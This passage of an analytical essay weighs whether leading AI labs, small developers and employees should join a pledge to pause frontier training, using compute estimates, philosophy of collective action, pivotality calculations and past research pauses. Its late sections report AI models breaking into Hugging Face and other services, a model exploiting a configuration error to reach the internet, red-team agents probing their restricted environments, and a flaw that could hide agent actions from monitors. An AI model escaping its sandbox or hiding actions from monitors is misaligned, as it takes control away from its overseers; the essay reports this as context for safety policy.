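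Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. On these rough figures, 20 per cent more chips would make the leader's nearest rival about 10 per cent faster. The rival would gain about 0.6 months over a six-month stop, which would cut the delay to the frontier from three months to 2.4. If a third of the rival's speed also came from copying the leader, the delay would be about 3.6 months. In a six-week stop, the rival would gain only four or five days and remain behind, so the frontier would still be delayed by six weeks.

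For the small developer, this calculation gives an effect slightly below zero. If it gave up chips equal to 2 per cent of the leader's stock and the leader took them all, the leader would work about 1 per cent faster. A year of abstention would then bring the frontier forward by less than four days.

Staff may move as well, particularly those who joined to build the largest models. Anthropic has kept some of these engineers by reassigning them to safety. Customers may be harder to keep. ChinaTalk argues that if all American laboratories slowed down, their lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. But if one company stops alone, its customers can switch to other American companies, whose models are much closer substitutes. On the index that Tom's Hardware cites, Anthropic's best public model scores 65 and the best Chinese model 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Rivals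 need time to turn new revenue into chips, so losing customers to them matters more in a long stop than a short one.

### The employee

An employee who refuses to work on a large run usually changes who does the work. The effect on the frontier is:

reduction in progress = (employee's contribution − replacement's contribution) + what the replacement would otherwise have contributed

Suppose the employee contributes 10 units of progress and the replacement 9. If the replacement comes from outside AI, total progress falls by only 1 unit. If the replacement leaves a rival where they contributed 6 units, the reduction is 7, at least until the rival fills its own vacancy. If the rival then hires someone from outside AI who contributes 5, the reduction shrinks to 2. Anything the employee does in their next job to advance the frontier offsets the reduction further and could cancel it entirely.

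If the replacement would otherwise have worked on safety, refusal slows the frontier by only 1 unit, and safety research loses a researcher. The same comparison applies to safety work when someone who does it resigns in protest.

An employee's departure has a tiny effect on the frontier if many others do similar work. If one of 2,000 equally productive researchers leaves a leading laboratory and the post stays empty for three months, the laboratory loses one two-thousandth of three months' progress, or about an hour. The loss may be even smaller if chips limit the research, because the remaining staff can use the departed researcher's share of the chips.

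An employee's skills are scarce enough to matter if their post would stay empty for a long time and the work can't continue until someone fills it. Suppose only one engineer knows how to restart a failed run across 100,000 chips. If that engineer's refusal delays the run by two weeks, it could delay the frontier by two weeks, provided the laboratory leads its competitors by at least that much. An employee can estimate this roughly by asking how long the last comparable vacancy lasted and whether it delayed any runs.

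The public evidence on how scarce suitable researchers are is indirect. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, and the richest laboratories often poach researchers from others. Such pay suggests that suitable people are hard to find, but a company willing to pay it can also fill a vacancy quickly, perhaps by hiring from a rival. AI may also be making some staff easier to replace. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress to AI.

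### What the participant gives up

A developer that is ahead can lose much of its lead by holding back. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its model Mythos from February to June. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

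Investors showed no sign of treating the six-week delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise can't show what investors thought of the delay. It also can't show how they would react to a six-month stop, which would leave the leader behind its competitors.

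If the leader falls behind, it might also lose influence over how others handle safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take more interest in that practice. This works only while people want to work at Anthropic, but a laboratory a few months behind could probably still attract such recruits.

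The employee's loss of pay comes sooner than the small developer's loss of growth and is much easier to predict.

### Whether safety work needs a frontier position

Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to others (quoted in Lawfare). Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, and researchers without access to them can't study it or test defences against it. A developer that drops back also leaves the riskiest decisions to whoever overtakes it. Astral Codex Ten reports a related objection, that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to comply with a voluntary pause and so the most likely to fall behind.

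This supports staying close to the frontier more than it supports never stopping. A developer with a three-month lead that stops for six weeks is still ahead when it resumes, and it still has plenty to study in its existing models. The break-ins of 2026 involved models that developers had already trained. Anthropic's delay counts against the broadest form of the claim, because the company decided that it could and should improve its alignment and security before training the next model.

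A careful developer that leads the frontier can also speed up the developers it worries about. If ChinaTalk is right about fast-following, every model the leader releases helps less careful followers build their own. The leader would have to subtract this harm from the good its safety research does. It could avoid some of the harm by training new models without releasing them, but it would then lose the revenue that funds the research.

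Outsiders can do some safety work without training frontier models themselves, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic. But a developer that had fallen behind would need its rivals to grant it similar access.

The claim is most convincing when a long stop would leave a developer without access to models whose dangers differ in kind from those of its current models. A monitor that catches misbehaviour in today's models might fail on the next generation, and researchers might not find out until they could test it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, the developer should worry more about whether it can return to the frontier afterwards than about missing a few months with the newest model. The developer could make the claim easier to judge by listing which planned safety projects need the next model and which can use the current one.

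### The three participants compared

A small developer's abstention, which otherwise has a near-zero effect, could slow other laboratories if they build on a base model it releases openly, even though the frontier would still advance. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays a view that other Chinese laboratories keep up partly by building on DeepSeek's openly released base model.

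| Effect | Leading developer, three months ahead | Small developer, a year behind | Employee of a frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct delay to the frontier | Up to three months in the simple model; perhaps only days if other research continues | Near zero | Near zero for most; uncertain for a rare specialist |
| Slowing of followers | Uncertain; delays the frontier further only if the stop outlasts the lead | Near zero, unless others build on its models | Near zero |
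| Help to rivals from freed chips, staff and customers | Uncertain; probably small in a six-week stop | Near zero | Uncertain; depends on the next job and where the replacement comes from |
| Loss of revenue or pay | Uncertain; probably much larger if a rival overtakes it | Near zero until the limit applies | Predictable, and possibly large |
| Loss of safety research and influence | Uncertain; probably small in a six-week stop | Near zero | Uncertain; depends on the person's role and on the replacement |

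## When a negligible effect still gives a reason to join

People call an effect negligible when it is tiny, when it is unlikely, or when it doesn't exist. An employee whose resignation slows the frontier by an hour has a tiny effect. A laboratory has a small chance of a large effect if its signature might bring a pledge up to the number of members it needs. A developer a year behind usually has no effect on when the frontier advances. All three can say that joining makes no difference, but the excuse is much better in some cases than in others.

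In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) separately examines several arguments for thinking a single act or refusal insignificant, including "if I don't do it, someone else will." That argument is about replaceability, so an employee can answer it only by estimating who would take over the work. Arguments from the size or likelihood of the effect need different answers.

### A tiny but certain effect

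A participant who cares about everyone the pledge would protect can multiply a tiny effect by the number of people who benefit. Suppose a year's delay at the frontier would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one percentage point, and that every hour of the year contributes equally. An hour's delay would then lower the chance by about one in 880,000, which saves about 9,000 lives in expectation. An employee who accepted these figures, and whose resignation would cause an hour's delay, could hardly cite the shortness of the delay as a reason not to resign.

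The one percentage point is only an illustration. Someone who thinks delay doesn't improve safety would value the hour at zero, and someone who expects AI to produce new medicines might value it below zero. But they would be disagreeing about the value of delay. If a year of delay is worth a great deal, an hour can be worth a lot too.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described five "mistakes in moral mathematics". Three of them are to ignore an effect because it is small, because nobody can perceive it, or because it is unlikely. The other two are to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves, and to judge an act only by its own effects when it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

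In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) retells Drops of Water, Parfit's example of an effect nobody can perceive. Ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart bound for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop, which seems too little for him to feel. But if everyone keeps their pint for that reason, the men get nothing.

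Glover had earlier imagined a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead of one whole bowl, so no villager would notice any one bandit's theft, but the villagers still go hungry. Under his principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Pomona College's lecture notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), list the example beside his distinction between discrimination thresholds and absolute thresholds. An act below a discrimination threshold makes things slightly worse without anyone being able to tell, whereas an act below an absolute threshold, such as the number of votes a candidate needs, changes nothing that matters. Divisibility works for harms that come in degrees, so it suits hours of delay better than a pledge that fails unless eight laboratories join.

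In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) finds it hard to believe that pain can get worse without the victim feeling it. In his version of another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each control a switch that slightly increases the current through a victim. The victim reports no pain with every switch off and a great deal with every switch on. His report must change somewhere in between, so at least one switch makes a difference he can feel. According to *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023), Nefsky does not think such arguments succeed. An AI pledge largely avoids this dispute because its purpose is to reduce a risk, and a risk can fall by one in a million without anyone feeling the change.

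### A small chance of a large effect

Some pledges would slow the frontier only if enough laboratories joined. Let k be the number of members the pledge needs, and n the number of other laboratories that could join. A participant is pivotal if exactly k − 1 of the others join. If each of them joins independently with probability p, then:

chance of being pivotal = C(n, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1−p)^(n−k+1)

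C(n, k−1) is the number of groups of k − 1 laboratories among the n others. The next term is the chance that every laboratory in a given group joins, and the last is the chance that all the laboratories outside it decline.

Suppose ten laboratories could join and the pledge needs eight to succeed. A laboratory is pivotal only if exactly seven of the other nine join. There are 36 groups of seven, so if each of the others joins independently with probability p = 0.7, the chance of being pivotal is 36 × 0.7^7 × 0.3^2, or about 27 per cent. This gives the laboratory a reason to join if that chance multiplied by the benefit of a successful pledge exceeds what it loses by joining. The table assumes that a member bears this loss whether or not the pledge succeeds.

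| Members the pledge needs, out of ten | Chance that each other laboratory joins (p) | Chance of being pivotal | Joining pays if the benefit exceeds the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 | 17% | 5.8 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 260 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 4% | 25 |

A participant is most likely to be pivotal when the others are likely to fall one member short. At p = 0.3 they rarely get close to seven. At p = 0.9 they reach eight without the participant about 77 per cent of the time, so its signature is less likely to matter than at p = 0.7. A pledge that needs all ten gives each laboratory a veto, but the veto rarely matters because at p = 0.7 the other nine all join only 4 per cent of the time.

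The answer also depends on whose benefit the participant counts, so two executives could agree on every probability and still disagree about joining. Suppose a successful pledge is worth $1 billion to each of the ten laboratories, and joining costs each of them $500 million. With a 27 per cent chance of being pivotal, a laboratory that considers only itself expects joining to bring it about $270 million, which is less than the cost, so it should decline. A laboratory that counts the benefit to all ten expects joining to produce about $2.7 billion, so it should join. Counting the benefit to the public strengthens the case further.

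### Why the formula can mislead

The formula assumes that each laboratory decides independently of the others, which is doubtful. Laboratory executives read about the same accidents, face the same governments and watch each other closely. Most of them could decide at once to join after a frightening incident, or to stay out because of a hostile president.

Suppose the political climate is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good climate each laboratory joins with probability 0.95, and in a bad one with probability 0.45. The average is still 0.7, but the chance of being pivotal falls from 27 per cent to about 5. The laboratories now tend to make the same choice, so it is less common for exactly seven to join. A participant that carefully estimates p for each rival can still greatly overestimate its chance of being pivotal if it ignores the influences the rivals share.

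Information can also raise a laboratory's chance of being decisive. If a pledge needs eight of ten laboratories to work, and the organisers approach them one at a time and publish each answer, the last laboratory will know whether its signature matters. It decides whether the pledge works if seven others have signed, but can't help if only six have.

A developer whose runs do not count towards success has zero chance of being pivotal. Suppose the frontier slows if eight of the ten laboratories able to build frontier models abstain, and the small developer isn't one of the ten. If seven of them abstain, the small developer cannot become the eighth by abstaining too, and the remaining three can still advance the frontier.

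Careless drafting could make the small developer decisive in a different way. If the pledge takes effect once "eight developers" have signed, the small developer's signature could be the eighth and oblige seven frontier laboratories to stop. But if slowing the frontier takes eight of those laboratories, the pledge would be in force and still fail. Before the small developer concludes that it is pivotal, it should check whether the threshold is based on signatures or on the frontier training runs that signatories would forgo.

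### Unknown thresholds

In many collective problems, nobody knows how many participants are enough. Kagan argues that this ignorance doesn't remove the reason to act. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so buying a chicken causes one more to be ordered on average. The crate size doesn't matter, because if it takes T purchases to trigger an order for T chickens, the expected effect of one purchase is (1/T) × T = 1 chicken.

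Kagan then corrects a simplification. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on whether the buyer is the 25th customer. If customers buy exactly 150 chickens, any one of them could have prevented the last order by buying nothing. If they buy 67, none of them could have, because the butcher would have placed the same two orders for 66. For a customer who doesn't know the total, there is still a 1 in 25 chance that it is a multiple of 25, which would make every purchase decisive.

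The same reasoning can apply to the employee's hour. Suppose evaluators start testing a new model at the first 9 a.m. after its training run ends. If the run would have ended at 3 a.m., an hour's delay doesn't change when testing starts. If it would have ended at 8:30 a.m., an hour's delay postpones the tests by a day. If every finishing time is equally likely, the employee has a 1 in 24 chance of delaying the tests by 24 hours, so the average delay is one hour.

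Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that people usually know more than Kagan's argument assumes. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. The man would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. For one extra sale to lead to one extra T-shirt on average, that sale would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of pushing the total past 18,000. Anyone who knows the sales history can see that the real chance is far lower. The unsold stock is a buffer that absorbs the effect of a single purchase, and Budolfson thinks even a small buffer does this if it is reliable.

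Laboratories may have buffers too. Suppose a laboratory has fixed a launch for 1 March, expects to finish all its work on 1 February and has never been more than a week late. If it missed the launch date, it would postpone the launch by two weeks, or 336 hours. An hour's delay in training would then delay the launch by an hour on average only if it had a 1 in 336 chance of making the laboratory miss the date. Given the laboratory's record, the chance is probably much smaller. Laboratories racing each other may leave less slack, and an employee is more likely than an outsider to know how often late runs have delayed a launch.

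Budolfson also argues that the number of people involved matters less than how far they are from the threshold. Suppose management would cancel a run if 800 of its 2,000 researchers refused to work on it. If each refuses independently with probability 0.4, any one researcher has about a 1.8 per cent chance of deciding the outcome. If the probability is 0.35, the chance is less than one in two million. If cancelling the run delayed the frontier by a month, one refusal would delay it on average by about 13 hours at a probability of 0.4, and by about one second at 0.35.

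But a researcher would rarely know the probability that precisely. If they know only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely, their chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 400. Their refusal then adds about 1.8 hours of expected delay, which is more than an equal share of the month among 800 people. So Kagan's argument is a reasonable guide for someone who doesn't know how close the group is to its threshold. Budolfson's objection succeeds when a participant has good evidence that the group is far from it. A laboratory deciding on a pledge will often have such evidence, since it can read the list of signatories.

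Kagan accepts that such evidence can remove the reason entirely. If a reliable caller proves to a customer that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day, one more purchase does no expected harm, at least if it doesn't encourage anyone else. The small developer is in the same position even without knowing how many frontier laboratories will abstain, because its own runs are not part of the total.

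A blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), replies to Budolfson that the strongest arguments against acting alone are equally arguments against acting as a group. If a laboratory could keep to its schedule even when everyone who might take part refused, refusing together would achieve no more than refusing alone. That seems right for a protest that is bound to stay small, but it doesn't settle the case in which 800 refusals would stop the run and each researcher correctly expects only 100. One more refusal would then be futile, even though 800 researchers could succeed together. Those researchers need a reason to expect more of their colleagues to refuse.

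### Helping without making the difference

These calculations assume that an act helps only if things might have gone differently without it. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, rejects that assumption. In a large election, she says, many people vote because they think their vote helps get their candidate elected, and she doubts they imagine it will decide the result. She thinks these voters are getting something right.

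Not every contribution helps, however. In Asker's summary of Nefsky's theory, an act can help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts, the outcome might fail at least partly because too few people act that way, and might succeed at least partly because enough do. Asker illustrates a useless contribution with passengers who use buckets to scoop water out of a sinking ship whose infallible pumps will start just in time. The buckets may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but none of them helps, because the pumps had already guaranteed that outcome. Without the pumps, each bucket could help even if the ship would have survived without it.

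On this view, the employee may have a reason to refuse. If enough refusals would stop the run, and nobody yet knows whether there will be enough, each refusal can help. But if management could replace every refuser before the run began, the replacements would be like the pumps, and refusing would not delay the run.

It is harder to say whether the small developer has a reason to join, because the answer depends on how we describe its act. The small developer isn't doing the relevant act if that act is "a frontier laboratory abstains", but it is if the act is "an AI developer signs the pledge", and the pledge might well fail because too few AI developers sign. Yet the small developer's chips and plans are the same under both descriptions. A natural solution is to count only acts that could contribute to the slowdown itself, which would exclude the small developer.

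Nefsky's later paper supports that solution. It discusses Wieland and van Oeveren's proposal that people have a reason to add to a quantity, such as the water in the cart, if doing so makes them part of a group whose additions together do good. The proposal might give the small developer a reason to abstain, since abstaining reduces the total compute that the world uses for training. Nefsky objects with a case in which people buy food for starving hikers from a vending machine. Granola bars cost four dollars and the machine gives no change, so a ten-dollar bill buys two bars. The other two dollars add to the money in the machine without feeding anyone, much as the small developer's unused compute reduces the world total without slowing the frontier.

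A reason to help must also have some strength if it is to be weighed against a salary. Asker argues that Nefsky's theory fails by her own standards, one of which is that the reason must be strong enough to outweigh small costs and inconveniences. Nye (2024) argues that reasons to contribute should be proportional to the expected benefits, even if someone can help without making the difference. On Nye's view, a participant who has worked out their expected effect can't then count having helped as a large additional reason.

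An example that Kagan takes from Parfit gives a good argument for that restriction. Five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If each may claim a share of five lives, the fifth person could justify joining the group instead of saving someone else alone, and one more person would die. The employee could make the same mistake by giving up valuable safety research to become the 900th person to refuse when 800 are enough.

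Nefsky argues only that people must help often enough over time, not at every opportunity. Someone concerned about climate change, for example, must refrain from driving and flying enough of the time. An employee who makes many choices about what to work on could apply that standard, but it gives little guidance to a laboratory deciding once whether to join a pledge.

### If others reason the same way

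In a 1983 *Scientific American* column, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on influencing other people. He argued that if several people face the same choice and all reason well, they will reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that would be best if everyone chose it. He called this superrationality.

Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends, who each chose once whether to cooperate or defect in a Prisoner's dilemma against all the others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Instead, fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Similar reasoning did not lead to the same choice, even among friends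 he had invited to think carefully.

The argument can still work with a weaker similarity. A participant that uses its own choice as evidence would calculate:

expected gain from joining = [chance of success if it joins − chance of success if it declines] × benefit − cost

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that enough rivals will join if it joins and a 20 per cent chance if it declines, and that these chances differ only because the laboratories think alike. It would then join if the benefit of enough rivals joining were more than ten times its own cost of joining, even if it had no chance of being pivotal. This calculation uses the laboratory's estimate of what its rivals will actually do, so it differs from asking what would happen if everyone declined.

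The standard objection is that the laboratory's choice can be evidence of its rivals' choices without influencing them. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but holding up the needle won't prevent the storm. If the rivals' boards have already voted in private, the laboratory can't change their votes. It may learn something encouraging about them by joining, but it would also give up training runs that it could have kept by declining. On this view, the ten-point difference gives it no reason to join.

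Hofstadter's argument is most persuasive for near-identical decision-makers. Suppose two laboratories each ask a copy of the same AI model whether to join, give it the same facts, and always follow its advice. If the model gives the same answer every time, neither laboratory can reasonably plan on declining while the other joins, and both do better if the model recommends joining. A critic can still say that each laboratory would have been better off declining, whatever the other copy answered. Philosophers still disagree about that case, but a participant need not resolve it if it is much less like its rivals than the two copies are like each other.

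Real laboratories are much less alike. A leader risks its position by stopping, while its nearest rival might welcome the time to catch up. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which worry about similar dangers, responded differently in November. One delayed, and the other asked for shared standards. The other leading laboratories quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay, but they had read it first, so their agreement is better evidence of influence than of laboratories reaching the same conclusion independently. Endorsing the essay also didn't require any of them to give up a training run.

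A participant may also have most of the evidence about its rivals before it decides. If its executives notice that the summer's break-ins have made them want to join, they can already infer that rivals who read the same reports may feel the same. They then learn little more about those rivals by signing.

The small developer probably has more in common with other small developers than with the leaders. Its choice might be good evidence that dozens of them will join, but even together they would not change the frontier. The argument is more useful to the employee, who has thousands of colleagues with similar jobs and information. An employee who is persuaded by a reason to refuse can guess that some colleagues will be too. Asking them would give better evidence than the employee's own inclination, and might persuade some of them to refuse.

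## Estimating whether the others will join and keep the pledge

A participant needs to estimate two probabilities for each rival: j, the chance that it joins, and k, the chance that it keeps the pledge once it has joined. How people responded in the past when asked to hold back from research is usually better evidence than what colleagues and rivals say they intend to do, because intentions in this industry change within months.

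chance that a rival abstains = j × k

When calculating the chance of being pivotal, p should be the probability that a laboratory joins multiplied by the probability that it then keeps the pledge, because a laboratory that signs and then trains in secret doesn't slow anything. Suppose a pledge needs eight of ten laboratories, and each joins independently with probability 0.7. The chance that at least eight join is about 38 per cent. If each member also has a one in five chance of breaking the pledge, the chance that at least eight join and keep it falls to 11 per cent.

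To judge how well a past case predicts a new one, the participant should find out whom the organisers asked, what those who held back gave up, whether others could see a breach, how long the restraint lasted and why it ended.

### Two pauses that scientists kept

In 1974 biologists had just learnt to splice DNA from one organism into another. That July, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but no serious breach came to light. About seven months later, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California replaced the deferral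 with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier.

Biologists gave up fairly little by complying, because the letter covered a small part of a new field and they could do other experiments in the meantime. Its signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and so had as much to lose as anyone. A secret experiment would have brought little reward, because biologists earn credit by publishing and a publication would have revealed the breach.

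The pressure to break the rules grew once a valuable result was within reach. In 1977 Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, had used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. By then, official guidelines had replaced the voluntary deferral.

The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. On 20 January 2012, they and other leading flu researchers, 39 in all, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it. They resumed a year later, on 23 January 2013, but asked laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories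 elsewhere, to wait for the US government's rules.

The pause lasted six times as long as its signatories had promised. They had tied its end to a discussion that took longer than expected, and many of them depended on public funders who also wanted rules in place before the work resumed. Few laboratories could do the work safely, and most of those had signed. Fouchier and Kawaoka also lost less than they might have, because both published their existing results during the pause.

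These cases show that competitors can keep a promise even without a formal penalty for breaking it, but AI laboratories are probably less reliable than the cases suggest. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* mentions Asilomar and concludes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid limitations of the 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. A laboratory can also earn billions from a model without disclosing when or how it trained the model, so it could profit from a breach without revealing it.

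### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter of March 2023. The letter's signatories wanted all the key developers to join the six-month pause and outsiders to be able to verify it. If the laboratories didn't act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause.

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. In April, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sam Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was describing its schedule rather than agreeing to pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported. If that claim is right, Google, which had made no promise to pause, was training the kind of model the signatories had asked it not to train, during the six months they had specified.

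Elon Musk was the best-known signatory with plans to build such models. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and it released its first model, Grok, in November. xAI said Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so the letter's text didn't cover it. Emad Mostaque also signed, and in April his company, Stability AI, released language models far smaller than GPT-4. Both men could honour the request and continue with their plans. Before counting a signature as evidence of willingness to abstain, a participant should therefore check whether the pledge would stop any of the signatory's runs.

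Amodei dismissed a slowdown in 2023, but his reason may not apply to a new pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he recalls that a slowdown made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He considers current models a "gold mine" for such research and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His refusal in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence that he would refuse now.

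### Audits of earlier commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect their weights. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

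A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could score only public information and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. But a rival deciding whether to trust the company has the same limited information. If an abstention pledge relies on members to report their own compliance, outsiders may be unable to tell a member that quietly keeps the pledge from one that ignores it.

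The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 more closely resemble an abstention pledge. Each of the twenty companies that eventually signed agreed to publish a safety framework defining an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Twelve had published frameworks by late 2025, when *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost none of the companies had specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

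The researchers judged the documents against a demanding standard, so a score of 35 per cent doesn't mean a company broke 65 per cent of its promises. The missing pause thresholds are more worrying. Most signatories produced the document, which was easy to check and took little effort to write, but left out the part that might later have forced them to stop a run. A participant should expect the same of a new pledge that lets each member set its own limit.

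### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic made the clearest promise of this kind. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It removed that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the 29 months the promise lasted, Anthropic never announced a pause under it. In May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model would help people make weapons, it introduced stricter safeguards and released the model.

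Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead.

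Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *TIME* that he understood the change but thought it showed how unprepared society was for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when people would become alarmed.

The withdrawal should lower a rival's estimate of k for any promise the promiser can rewrite alone. Competition was intense in 2023 too, and Anthropic made the promise anyway, then dropped it when keeping it looked like a bigger sacrifice. But Anthropic's stated reason suggests it might keep a pledge its rivals also kept. The company also held back later in 2026, though no promise required it to, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that it would never stop a run.

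### Whether restraint spread in 2026

OpenAI was the first to hold back, after its models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one workload at a time what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In its August announcement, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitored.

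The largest planned run stayed paused longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Four days later OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra, which it considered capable of attacking well-protected systems without human guidance.

OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had paused in response could have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed. METR and Redwood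 Research, which also studies AI risks, had meanwhile reported weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic may well have paused some of its training even if OpenAI had not. Two weeks after OpenAI's August announcement, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to reveal a temporary pause. Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, but it did so after two incidents of its own, reported in late July. OpenAI's example may have influenced Anthropic's decision to talk about the pause more than its decision to pause.

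The chief executives' endorsements on 12 September are better evidence of influence. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within an hour, Altman early in the afternoon and Hassabis in the evening. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Berkowitz says Musk stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 letter.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting embedded evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) fairly criticizes this step for letting others watch Anthropic without slowing it down. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman agreed to match the step and called it a "great idea". He expected progress to remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". The promise to admit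 evaluators spread within hours, but neither company had then promised the other to give up a training run.

Rivals had some reason to be wary. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. A laboratory in second place could suspect that a slower race would preserve the leader's advantage. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise conclude that they were trying to capture their regulators.

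By December the two companies had partly met that challenge. OpenAI's September pause came after the endorsements, though the company's own incident is enough to explain it. Anthropic's six-week delay is the most likely case of restraint prompted by the September essay, but Amodei had written the essay himself. Neither Google nor Musk's company appears to have announced a delay to training.

All three leading laboratories kept releasing models. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) promotes it for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. It was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. It replaced a model that Google had introduced only on 1 October. Google compared Neon with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, according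 to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026).

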